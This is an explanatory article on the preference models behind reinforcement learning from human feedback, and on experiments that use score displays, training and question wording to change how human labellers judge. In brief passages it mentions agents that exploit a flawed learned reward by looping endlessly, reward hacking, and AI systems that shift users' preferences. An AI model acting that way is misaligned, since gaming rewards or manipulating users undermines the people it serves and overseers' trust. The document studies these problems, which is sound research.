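# Changing how people use their reward to give feedback: displays, training and question wording for better preference data

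## What a learning algorithm assumes about the person giving feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a computer program by asking people to judge its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program, called the agent, acts in some environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as it can. Someone has to write the rule that produces the reward, called the reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A programmer can write a reward function that roughly captures the task, but the robot will often learn behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. The paper's alternative was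 to show people pairs of short clips of the agent at work, ask which clip they preferred, and have an algorithm infer a reward function that would explain their answers.

To infer a person's reward from answers such as "the left clip", a learning algorithm needs a rule for how a person with a given reward would choose between two clips. Researchers call this rule a preference model. Most of the field has used the same one, and there is good reason to doubt that people follow it. The usual response is to look for a model that describes people better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the model and tries to change how people answer so that their answers fit it.

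### From labels to a reward function

A task consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and a rule that determines which state follows when the agent takes an action. On a grid, the state is the cell the agent occupies and an action is a move in one of four directions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A segment, written $\sigma$, is a short run of states and the actions that connect them. Christiano and colleagues used video clips one to two seconds long. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues usually used segments of three moves in their grid experiments.

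A person, called the labeller, sees two segments, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and says which is preferable. The algorithm stores the answer as a pair of numbers $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$: $(1, 0)$ if the labeller prefers the first segment, $(0, 1)$ if the second, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ if neither. The data excludes pairs that the labeller cannot compare. Neither segment comes with a reward, since the reward is what the algorithm is trying to find.

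Next comes the preference model. It scores each segment with a single number, the segment statistic, and turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If $f$ is a score for which higher is better, then

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2))}}$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". This is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of three points gives 95%, and no lead, however large, gives quite 100%. The formula goes back to a 1952 method by the statisticians Bradley and Terry for extracting scores from paired comparisons, and economists and psychologists know a version of it as the Luce-Shepard choice rule. Christiano and colleagues compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players estimates the probability that one will beat the other.

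Suppose now that the algorithm has a candidate reward function, $\hat r$. The candidate determines the scores, the scores determine the probabilities, and the algorithm can check those probabilities against what labellers actually said. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\big]$$

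The sum is over all labelled pairs. For a single pair with a clear answer, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the candidate reward function assigned to that answer. The loss is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction, 0.69 if the probability was 50%, and 3.0 if it was 5%. The algorithm adjusts $\hat r$ to minimize the total loss, which is the same as finding the reward function that makes the observed labels most likely. It then trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

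Christiano and colleagues needed only 30 minutes to five hours of human time per task, at three to five seconds per comparison, and labellers judged less than 1% of what the agent did. They also found that the bare formula underestimates how often labellers err. It implies that they almost never do when one segment is far better, but real people press the wrong button at some constant rate. Their version therefore assumes a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. Under that assumption, every label has a probability of at least 5%, so a single mistake adds at most about 3.0 to the loss. Without it, a mistake on a pair 20 points apart adds 20.

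Developers of language models use the same logistic rule. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes how it turns comparisons between two answers to a prompt into a score for each answer. In that setting the whole answer usually counts as one step, so many of the distinctions below disappear. They matter when behaviour takes place over several steps and a labeller sees only part of it.

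### Three statistics for scoring a segment

The formula leaves open what $f$ is. The simplest choice is to add up the rewards that the agent received during the segment. This is the partial return:

$$\Sigma_\sigma r = \sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} r_t$$

Here $|\sigma|$ is the number of moves and $r_t$ is the reward for move $t$. Christiano and colleagues used partial return. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a different model, still describes partial return as the assumption behind most existing work.

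Partial return ignores where the segment leaves the agent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash that looked certain but scrapes the wall. The scrape incurs a penalty and the crash has not happened yet, so the first clip has the higher partial return, though few people would prefer it. A similar difficulty arises in chess or football, where nothing in the middle of the game earns any reward, so every mid-game segment has the same partial return however good or bad the play.

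To do better, a statistic has to take the future into account, and that requires the notion of state value. The value of a state $s$ is the total reward an agent can expect from $s$ onwards if it acts optimally:

$$V^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ \text{optimal policy}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over whatever chance events may occur. A companion quantity, $Q^*(s, a)$, is the reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. If $a$ is the best action available, $Q^*(s,a)$ equals $V^*(s)$, and for any worse action it is lower. The gap is the price of the mistake, and regret is the sum of these gaps over the segment:

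$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

An optimal segment has zero regret, and every other segment has positive regret. Since less regret is better, the preference model scores each segment by the negative of its regret.

The remaining statistic is the change in expected return. It compares the agent's prospects at the end of the segment, together with whatever it earned on the way, with its prospects at the start:

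$$\Delta(\sigma) = \Big(\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_{\text{last}})\Big) - V^*(s_{\text{first}})$$

The regret and change-in-expected-return models both assume that the labeller knows a good deal, while the partial return model assumes only that they can add up rewards. To answer exactly as the regret model predicts, a person must be able to tell an optimal move from a poor one, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less plausible the less expertise the person has.

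### A worked example with a coin

The rewards in this example come from an illustration by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. A vehicle drives on a grid. Each move gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal gives $50$, and some cells hold a coin worth $1$. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so the value of its starting state is $50 - 5 = 45$.

In segment A the vehicle drives two cells farther from the goal, picks up a coin on the second cell, and comes back one cell. After these three moves it is six moves from the goal. In segment B it makes three moves straight towards the goal and ends two moves away.

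| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Value of the first state | 45 | 45 |
| Value of the last state | 44 | 48 |
| Change in expected return | −2 + 44 − 45 = −3 | −3 + 48 − 45 = 0 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

Segment A is one point ahead by partial return, so the logistic formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. It is three points behind by regret, which makes its chance about 5%. Both calculations assume the labeller places the same value on coins, moves and the goal.

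Suppose the labeller answers "B". Using the true rewards, the regret model gives this answer a probability of 95%, for a loss of 0.05. The partial return model gives it 27%, for a loss of 1.31, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving each answer 50%. If the labeller had answered "A", the loss would have been 3.05 for the regret model and 0.31 for the partial return model.

The loss matters because the algorithm does not know the true rewards and adjusts its estimates of them to reduce the loss. Let $k$ be the penalty for a move, $c$ the reward for a coin and $G$ the reward for reaching the goal, all unknown. Under partial return, B's lead over A is $-3k - (-3k + c) = -c$. The move penalties cancel and $G$ does not appear. Only lowering $c$ can make the answer "B" more likely, so an algorithm that assumes partial return treats this label as evidence that the labeller dislikes coins. Under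 regret, B's lead is $4k - c$, as long as driving straight to the goal is the best plan. An algorithm that assumes regret therefore treats the same label as evidence that a coin is not worth a detour of four extra moves, which is correct.

The cancelling of $k$ is one case of a general problem. Knox and colleagues showed that adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the partial return model's predictions for any two segments of equal length. But the constant can reverse the task. With a reward of $-1$ per step, the best policy is to reach the goal quickly, while with $+1$ it is to stay away from the goal forever. Labels that follow partial return on segments of equal length can't be used to tell these cases apart. Regret does not have this weakness, because a shift that changes which moves are best also changes the regrets.

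The percentages in the example depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would not change the best policy, but it would raise A's chance to 88% under partial return and lower it to about 0.2% under regret. Using a larger scale amounts to assuming that the labeller makes fewer random errors. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measure how well a preference model fits a set of labels, they therefore multiply the true rewards by whichever positive constant gives the best fit.

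### A winning lottery ticket

In the table above, change in expected return is simply regret with the sign reversed. This holds for every segment in a task without chance events. If an action always leads to the same next state, then $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is just $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$, the values of the intermediate states cancel when the gaps are added up, and what remains is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{first}}) - \Big(\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_{\text{last}})\Big) = -\Delta(\sigma)$$

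The equality does not hold when outcomes depend on chance, as in a lottery. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of paying 50. It returns 0.5 on average, so buying it means an average loss of 0.5. The best decision is not to buy, so the value of the starting state is 0. The value of the last state is also 0, because nothing happens after the draw.

| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
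|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket and wins | +49 | +49 | 0.5 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Does not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buying the winning ticket was a poor decision with an excellent outcome. Change in expected return reflects the outcome, so a labeller who follows it will almost certainly prefer the winning ticket to no ticket. Regret depends only on the decision, which was the same for the winner and the loser, so both have a regret of 0.5. A labeller who follows regret prefers the winning ticket to no ticket only 38% of the time.

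The two statistics differ because of luck. At each step, luck is what the agent ended up with minus what it could have expected when it acted, $[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})] - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$. This is $49 - (-0.5) = 49.5$ for the winning ticket and $-1 - (-0.5) = -0.5$ for the losing ticket, and luck averages out to zero over many draws. Change in expected return equals luck minus regret, so without luck the two statistics would agree again, apart from their sign. For example, if the ticket were certain to pay nothing, buying it would have a regret of 1 and a change in expected return of −1.

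In the lottery example, partial return matches the change in expected return because the first and last states both have a value of zero. In the coin example, partial return differed from both of the other statistics. One example is therefore not enough to tell which statistic a labeller is using. This requires both pairs where the agent's final position matters and pairs where luck matters.

The statistic that labellers judge by also determines what an algorithm can learn from their labels. Knox and colleagues considered an agent that can either take a safe option worth 0 or gamble at even odds, losing 10 or winning some amount. Gambling is the better choice if the possible win is 11, and the safe option is better if it is 9. In both cases, a labeller who always prefers the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, so the algorithm cannot learn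 whether to gamble, however many of these labels it gets. A labeller who judges by change in expected return gives the same ranking. But one who judges by regret prefers the gamble, won or lost, when the possible win is 11, and the safe option when it is 9.

That result assumes that labellers never make random errors. If they made the errors that the logistic formula allows, the frequency of each answer would give some information about the size of the win. Regret labels also lack information, because they show no preference between winning and losing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that one might deliberately collect both kinds of label, since partial-return labels show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and regret labels show that it is better not to buy the ticket.

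### The same wants, different answers

In both examples the labeller's reward function stays fixed while the label changes. Two people may agree completely about what coins, moves and goals are worth and still give opposite answers, because one adds up points and the other judges the driver's decisions. People with different reward functions can also give the same answer. For example, "B" fits someone who dislikes coins and adds up points equally as well as someone who values coins and judges decisions.

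More data does not necessarily help. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who sees everything a person does and tries to separate what the person wants from the "planner", the process that turns wants into behaviour. The paper proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if the observer can choose any planner. A person's actions could come from a perfectly rational pursuit of a reward for doing exactly those actions, from a perfectly irrational pursuit of the opposite reward, or from a planner that produces the same actions whatever the person wants, even if they want nothing. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because these degenerate explanations are among the simplest. The observer therefore needs an assumption about the planner that comes from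 outside the data. The result applies to RLHF because choosing a label is a kind of behaviour, and the preference model is the assumption RLHF makes about the planner.

It is less clear how much harm a wrong assumption does. Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of the person can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of planner did far more damage than the irrationality itself. One simulated person was short-sighted and headed for a nearby reward because more distant rewards were out of view. An algorithm that assumed this person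 planned approximately rationally concluded that the nearby reward must be worth about as much as the distant one.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence in the other direction. It examines what happens when labellers judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. If the algorithm can give every move in every cell its own number, instead of one value for all coins and one cost for all moves, it learns how far each move falls short of the best one available, rather than the reward. In the coin example, that would be −2 for the first move of segment A, −1 for the move onto the coin and 0 for the move back. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still behaves optimally, because the best move in every state scores 0 and every mistake scores less. But if the learned numbers are slightly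 off, the moves around a loop can add up to more than zero, and the agent can then gain by repeating the loop and never finishing. With that problem addressed, Knox and colleagues judged treating the numbers as rewards "not particularly harmful", and they offered this as a reason why partial return has worked tolerably well despite fitting people poorly.

Researchers can reduce a mismatch between model and labeller by changing either one, and the conventional approach is to change the model. Knox and colleagues introduced the regret model in 2022 partly because it predicted people's unprompted labels better, and *SP3O* proposes a statistic somewhere between partial return and regret. A related approach is to choose comparisons for which both models give the same ranking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole episodes instead of short segments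 because partial return and regret always rank two episodes the same way if they share a starting point, run to the end and involve no chance events. However, a label on a whole episode gives little information about which step in it was good or bad.

The other approach is to change how people answer. The 2022 paper suggested in passing that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the labelling screen could influence which they judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed this suggestion into a research programme. They aimed to change how labellers get from their reward function to a label, while leaving the reward function itself alone.

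Changing how people give feedback is different from changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) deals with AI systems that change their users' preferences, and warns that training methods which treat preferences as fixed may reward a system for doing so in ways the users would not want. The paper compares eight possible definitions of alignment and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too risk-averse. Someone who learns to judge a drive by its decisions still cares about coins as much as before. But an outside observer sees only the labels, and a change in what people want can affect the labels in exactly the same way as a change in how they answer.

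Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying what labellers should want. They teach every labeller the same point values for a game, hide those values from the learning algorithm, and compare groups given different displays, lessons or questions. Any difference in labels between the groups should then come from how people use the points, unless one group learned them better, which the experiments have to rule out.

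Outside a game, no one assigns people a reward function, and they may not have a fixed one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research and psychology to argue that people often form a preference only when asked for it. For example, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent. In ratings of how harmful prompts are, excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. On contested questions, though, two wordings may produce different answers, with no underlying reward function to show which is more faithful.

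## Showing labellers the score or the cost of a mistake

The most direct way to get people to judge by a particular number is to show it to them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this first, with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers compared short drives in a delivery game, in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and usually loses a point or two for each move. While labelling, one group saw each drive's score, another saw how many points each drive had lost compared with the best possible route, and a control group saw only the drives.

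### What was on the screen

Every worker began with the same lesson, driving the van around practice maps and watching four numbers change. The "score" was the partial return. The "best possible score from start" was the value of the first state. The "best possible score given your moves" was the score so far plus the value of the van's current state. The "opportunity cost" was the difference between the two best possible scores, which is the regret of the drive. The lesson explained it as the minimum amount of money lost by not taking the best route. The control group was therefore also introduced to the idea of regret, and the groups differed only in which numbers stayed on the screen during labelling.

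For the two segments in the earlier coin example, the screens would have looked like this:

| Group | Segment A (detour for a coin) | Segment B (straight to the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Score display | Score −2 (moves −3, coin +1) | Score −3 (moves −3) |
| Cost display | Best possible from start 45, given your moves 42, opportunity cost 3 | Best possible from start 45, given your moves 45, opportunity cost 0 |
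| Control | No numbers | No numbers |

All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told the display groups to use the numbers. The word "behavior" may nudge people towards judging the driver's decisions. This can't explain a difference between the groups, since they all read the same question, but it may have made every group's labels look more like regret. Later experiments used "Which path do you prefer?" as the neutral wording.

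The workers lived in the United States, had completed at least 100 earlier jobs with an approval rating of 99% or more, and earned $5. After exclusions, the score group had 39 people, the cost group 43 and the control group 42. Each person labelled between 35 and 50 pairs, and no two people saw the same pairs.

### How far the labels moved

The simplest measure is noiseless accuracy, the share of labels that match the drive with the better statistic.

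| Statistic | Control group | Group that saw the statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |

Both differences are significant at p < 0.001. The display groups also have a lower cross-entropy loss, which allows for random errors, at p < 0.01, although these tests treat labels from the same person as independent. The advantage held at every positive reward scaling that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, so it doesn't depend on how noisy one assumes the labellers to be.

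The score display produced the larger shift, 27 percentage points against 20. It also made people give much less weight to whether the van had ended up in a better position, which the control group considered along with the points it had collected. This is a judgement from looking at Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' plots of the labels, but it fits the accuracy figures.

Even so, about a quarter of the labels in each display group did not match the number on the screen. The experiment did not record people's reasons, but its design suggests several. One is that the workers were not told to treat the number as the answer. Someone who sees a score of −2 for a van that detoured to fetch a coin, and −3 for a van that drove straight to its destination, may well decide that the second van behaved better and that the one-point difference doesn't matter.

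The cost display also contained three numbers: the best possible score at the start of the drive, the best score still achievable at the end, and the opportunity cost, which is the difference between them. Only the opportunity cost measured regret. In most of the pairs the two drives started from different places, so the numbers could favour different drives. Suppose one van starts three moves from the destination, moves away, comes back, and then takes one step forward. Its best possible score falls from 47 to 45, so the opportunity cost is 2. Another van starts 20 moves away and makes three perfect moves, so its best possible score stays at 30 and the opportunity cost is 0. A worker who compares the best scores still achievable will pick the first van, although the second has lower regret.

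Ties are a third possible reason. Any three moves along plain road score −3, so many pairs have equal scores. A worker who picks one option from such a pair has not contradicted the display, but the noiseless model predicts no preference, so the choice cannot match it. Some workers presumably also paid little attention.

### A number offered as a tie-breaker

People can also disregard a number because they disagree with it. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a labelling screen with a display much like the score display. The method starts with a rough reward function, such as one written by an engineer, and uses labels to learn a correction that is added to it. To test it, five volunteers compared animated clips of a simulated robot arm trying to open a window, with each clip's total reward shown above it. The volunteers had a budget of 400 comparisons,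 chose a clip with the left or right arrow key, and were supposed to avoid ties.

Cao and colleagues meant the number only to help labellers with pairs that were hard to decide. They show one kind of comparison in which most labellers chose the clip with the lower total. They say this is because a clip can score well and still look clumsy or indirect to a viewer.

They don't report how often this happened, and no group labelled without the number, so the study can't show how much the display influenced people. The result is also harder to interpret than the delivery game's, because the volunteers got a description of the task and a short practice round but no lesson in how the simulator awards points. The simulator's reward depends on how close the gripper is to the window handle and how close the handle is to its open position, with no separate term for graceful movement. A volunteer who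 wanted the arm to move gracefully therefore had a different reward function from the one behind the number. Everyone in the delivery game learned the same points, so ignoring the score there is better evidence that people used the points in a different way.

### The groups judged different mixes of pairs

The comparison between the groups in the delivery game also has a weakness. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected the labels in two stages. In the first stage, every segment had three moves, and the pairs covered a wide range of driving, including pairs on which partial return and regret disagree. In each pair of the second stage, one van reached the destination or hit a sheep in fewer than three moves, while the other kept driving for all three.

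| Group | First-stage pairs | Second-stage pairs | Second-stage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 1,359 | 1,173 | 46% |
| Cost display | 1,501 | 1,030 | 41% |
| Control | 1,418 | 375 | 21% |

In the second stage, 25 labellers saw the score display, 22 saw the cost display and only 8 were in the control group. They were probably not the same people as in the first stage, since anyone who did both stages would have labelled about 80 pairs, well over the limit of 50.

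The mix matters because many second-stage pairs are easy. If only one van hits a sheep, it has both the lower score and the higher regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded anyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, so the remaining labels on these pairs can hardly contradict either model. If one van reaches the destination and the other doesn't, the first scores about 50 points higher, and most people would choose it for any number of reasons. The display groups had about twice the control group's share of such pairs, which would raise their accuracy even if nobody looked at the numbers.

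It is possible to work out how much of the improvement the mix could explain. Assume that the accuracy figures cover both stages, and take the most extreme case, in which everyone in every group labelled every second-stage pair as the target model predicts. The control group's 48.6% for partial return would then imply an accuracy of 35% on first-stage pairs. With the score group's mix of pairs, the same behaviour would give

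$$0.54 \times 35\% + 0.46 \times 100\% \approx 65\%$$

The score group reached 75.3%. The same calculation for regret gives 67%, while the actual figure was 75.8%. The mix could therefore account for up to 17 of the 27 points for partial return and 11 of the 20 points for regret, which leaves at least 10 and 9 points that it can't explain. The true effect of the displays probably lies between these minimums and the published figures, because some second-stage pairs must have been harder than the extreme case assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have made their code and labels public, so anyone can repeat the comparison on first-stage pairs alone.

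The removal of some workers from the data is harder to correct for. After labelling, each worker took a survey about the rules of the game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded those who scored below 4.5 out of 7, a threshold they chose by looking at the distribution of scores. The number of people removed by this rule and the rule about sheep is unknown, because a data management error destroyed the records. It may have been large, since similar rules removed 19 of 49 people in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the main question experiment.

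Exclusions can distort a comparison if a display affects who passes. A careless worker in the score group might avoid choosing a sheep because the screen shows a score of about −50, while an equally careless worker in the control group chooses it and is removed. That would leave more careless people in the score group and make the display look less effective than it was. If the display instead confused some workers so much that they failed, removing them would make it look more effective than it was. Without the records, it is impossible to tell whether either happened, or whether the control group's second stage had only 8 people because of exclusions or because fewer people took part.

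### What the algorithm learned

Better agreement with a preference model is only useful if it leads to a better reward function. To test whether it does, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly cut each group's data to 1,793 labels, the size of the control group's data, and divided it into training sets of equal size. They learned a reward function from each training set, assuming the target preference model, and computed the best policy for that reward function. They then measured how often these policies were near-optimal under the true rewards, meaning they scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving is 0 and optimal driving is 1. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the data and with training sets of several sizes.

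Labels from the score group produced near-optimal driving more often than control labels at every size except the largest, where the two groups did equally well. The cost display showed a similar advantage for learning with regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues read these results from the curves and did not test them for significance.

The datasets still had different mixes of pairs after they were cut to the same size. Of the 1,793 labels in each, about 830 in the score group and 730 in the cost group would come from the second stage, compared with 375 in the control group. This is a serious problem for partial return, because the second stage existed to supply the pairs that learning with partial return needs. Those pairs help with a weakness Knox and colleagues identified, which is that a constant added to every move's reward cancels out between segments of equal length. If one segment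 ends after a single move and the other lasts three, the constant counts once in the first and three times in the second, so the label carries information about it.

The score group may therefore have done better partly because its training sets contained more of these informative pairs. That would also explain why its advantage disappeared at the largest size, where even the control group had plenty of them. But the same pattern would appear if the display simply made labels more consistent, since consistency matters less when there are many labels to average over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later showed how much such pairs matter. In the training experiment, adding 50 computer-labelled examples to each group's data made learning with partial return succeed more often at every training-set size. Learning with regret does not depend on these pairs in the same way, so the result for the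 cost display is easier to trust.

### Learning the rule or learning the points

The displays may instead have changed the labels by reminding people what things were worth. Someone who has forgotten that brick carries a larger penalty than ordinary road will label some pairs wrongly by any statistic, and a screen that lists the penalties would correct those mistakes. The labels would then fit the target model better without any change in how people use their reward function. The same objection applies to every intervention that gives people extra exposure to the points.

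Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that some of this may have happened but expect the effect to be small, for two reasons. The first is that they kept labels only from people who had passed the survey. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because none of the survey's seven questions was about how many points anything was worth. They covered, for example, whether hitting a roadblock carries a penalty and whether driving on brick is ever a good idea. Workers also took the survey after labelling, so they could have learned some of the answers from the display.

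Their second reason is stronger. Partial return predicted the score group's labels best, and regret predicted the cost group's labels best. If a display only improved people's knowledge of the points, the group with the best knowledge should fit both preference models better than the other groups. The score group's reduced attention to the van's position also suggests that the display did more than improve knowledge, because a reminder that the destination is worth 50 points should make people care more about getting close to it.

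This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not a more complicated one, in which the two displays could have taught people different things. The score display listed the small amounts, such as coins and road surfaces, while the cost display showed the best total still within reach, which depends mostly on the destination. If one group learned more about coins and the other about the destination, each could fit its own model best without anyone adopting a new rule. A fairer test would show all groups the list of point values during labelling and add the score or the opportunity cost for only some of them.

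Besides any help with remembering points, the cost display reduced the planning needed to work out the best route from a given cell. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the game so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best move is often hard to find. A worker in the control group might have wanted to reward good decisions but failed to recognise them. With the opportunity cost on the screen, that worker could act on this intention more accurately. This is as useful to the learning algorithm as a change in the rule workers follow, but it suggests to designers of labelling screens that people who already lean towards regret need help with the calculation more than they need persuading.

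### Why nobody can use this display in practice

Displaying a score requires knowing the reward function, and displaying an opportunity cost also requires knowing the value of the best route from every state. In a real application, the labels are supposed to reveal the reward function. A developer who already had it could train the agent on it directly, without labellers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore present the experiment as a proof of concept that tests whether people's labels can be changed at all when they are shown all the information they need.

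A developer could replace the true numbers with estimates from a reward function learned so far, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this. If an estimate is wrong and people follow it, their labels will support the mistake and the next estimate will repeat it. A developer would therefore want labellers who sometimes overrule the number on the screen, as some volunteers overruled the total in the window task.

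The experiment did help in planning the later ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues split its data into smaller and smaller parts to find the smallest size at which the target model always made the display group's labels at least 100 times as likely as the control group's. They therefore chose 500 pairs per group for the training and question experiments. They also gave every group the same 500 pairs and replaced anyone they excluded, which corrected the uneven mix. But a sample large enough to detect the effect of printing the answer on the screen may be too small for a gentler intervention, such as changing a few words in the question.

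## Teaching labellers to follow a preference model

A developer who can't show labellers the numbers can still teach them a rule for choosing. In their training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group of labellers to choose the drive with the higher partial return and another to choose the one with the lower regret. Both groups then labelled drives without seeing the numbers. Both kinds of training changed the labels, but only the regret training led to better reward functions. This difference probably has more to do with the partial return model than with the labellers.

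### The lesson

The labellers came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research studies. They lived in the United States, spoke fluent English and earned $7.50. Each of the three groups had 10 people, and each person labelled 50 pairs from the shared set of 500. Both drives in a pair started from the same cell.

Instead of using technical terms, the lesson called partial return the "score so far", the value of the van's current state the "biggest possible score increase", and their sum the "biggest possible final score". Labellers didn't have to learn about regret, because when two drives start from the same cell, the one with the bigger possible final score has less regret. In the earlier coin example, the biggest possible final scores are 42 for the detour and 45 for the direct route, and the difference of 3 is the detour's regret. This shortcut works because nothing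 in the game depends on chance, so the same lesson also taught people to judge by change in expected return.

| Step | Partial return group | Regret group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Meet the quantity | Drive around practice maps with the "score so far" on the screen | Do the same with the "score so far", then the "biggest possible score increase", then the "biggest possible final score" |
| 2. Calculate it | Work out the score of three drives, with corrections | Work out the possible increase for three drives and the possible final score for three, with corrections |
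| 3. Label six pairs | No guidance | No guidance |
| 4. Learn the rule | Choose the higher score so far; detailed example | Choose the higher possible final score; detailed example |
| 5. Label six pairs | Feedback after each | Feedback after each |
| 6. Learn how not to choose | Ignore whether the van looks likely to score more later | Ignore which van merely has the higher score so far |
| 7. Label six more pairs | Feedback after each | Feedback after each |
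| 8. Label the 50 real pairs | "which path has the highest score so far?" | "which path has the highest biggest possible final score" |

The feedback explained why one drive was better even when the person had chosen it. Both groups practised on the same pairs, which came from different maps than the real pairs. In some practice pairs the scores were equal, in some the drive with the higher score also had less regret, and in others it had more. The last kind is essential because someone who practises only on pairs where the two rules agree can get every answer right without learning which rule to use. The warning in step 6 to avoid the other group's rule has the same purpose.

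The control group also drove around with the "score so far" on the screen and got the same explanation of it. They did no calculations and learned no rule for choosing. The question on their labelling screen was "Which path do you prefer?"

### Following a rule without agreeing with it

| Statistic | Control group | Group that learned to use the statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
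| Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |

These figures are noiseless accuracy. Cross-entropy loss also improved in both groups (p < 0.01).

The partial return lesson raised accuracy by 22 percentage points and the regret lesson by 7. Most of this gap comes from where people started. Without training, the control group's labels already matched regret more than two-thirds of the time, so the regret lesson had less to change. The two trained groups ended up at almost the same accuracy, close to the 75.3% and 75.8% that people reached when they could see the numbers. This suggests that a lesson can help about as much as showing the numbers, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different pairs.

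A quarter of the labels still didn't match, which is odd because the partial return group's question, "which path has the highest score so far?", has a correct answer. Some of the mismatches must be mistakes in adding up brick, coins and roadblocks. Others are probably ties, as in the display experiment, since the question encourages people to pick one path even when the scores are equal.

Training also made people more willing to answer. The control group chose "can't tell" for 27 of the 500 pairs, compared with 9 in the regret group and 3 in the partial return group.

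The evidence is stronger for the partial return effect than for the regret effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report p-values for accuracy of 0.0012 for partial return and 0.0025 for regret, and say they used Fisher's exact test. Applying that test to their percentages and dataset sizes instead gives far less than 0.000001 for partial return and about 0.02 for regret. Their summary of results names another test, which compares the groups pair by pair. That could explain the regret figure, but no test of this kind could give a value as high as 0.0012 for a difference of 22 percentage points.

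A bigger problem is that these tests, like those in the display experiment, treat labels from the same person as independent, and each group had only 10 people. If lasting differences between people accounted for 5% of the variation in whether labels match, 50 labels from one person would give only about as much information as 14 or 15 independent ones. The p-value for regret would then rise to about 0.2, while the one for partial return would stay below 0.001. The regret lesson may well have worked, but 10 people per group are too few to be sure of a 7-point change.

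After labelling, people rated how often they had agreed with the rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial return group averaged 4.2, near the middle of the scale. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since a t-test on the published averages and variances gives a p-value of about 0.002. Both groups found the explanations helpful, with averages of 6.4 and 5.8.

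So the partial return group followed a rule they often thought was wrong. This is mostly good for developers, because people can give the labels an algorithm needs without believing its assumptions. But each person labelled only 50 pairs, right after 12 practice pairs with feedback. Someone who labels for weeks and disagrees with the rule half the time may gradually go back to judging their own way. The regret group would have less reason to, since their rule was close to how people judge anyway.

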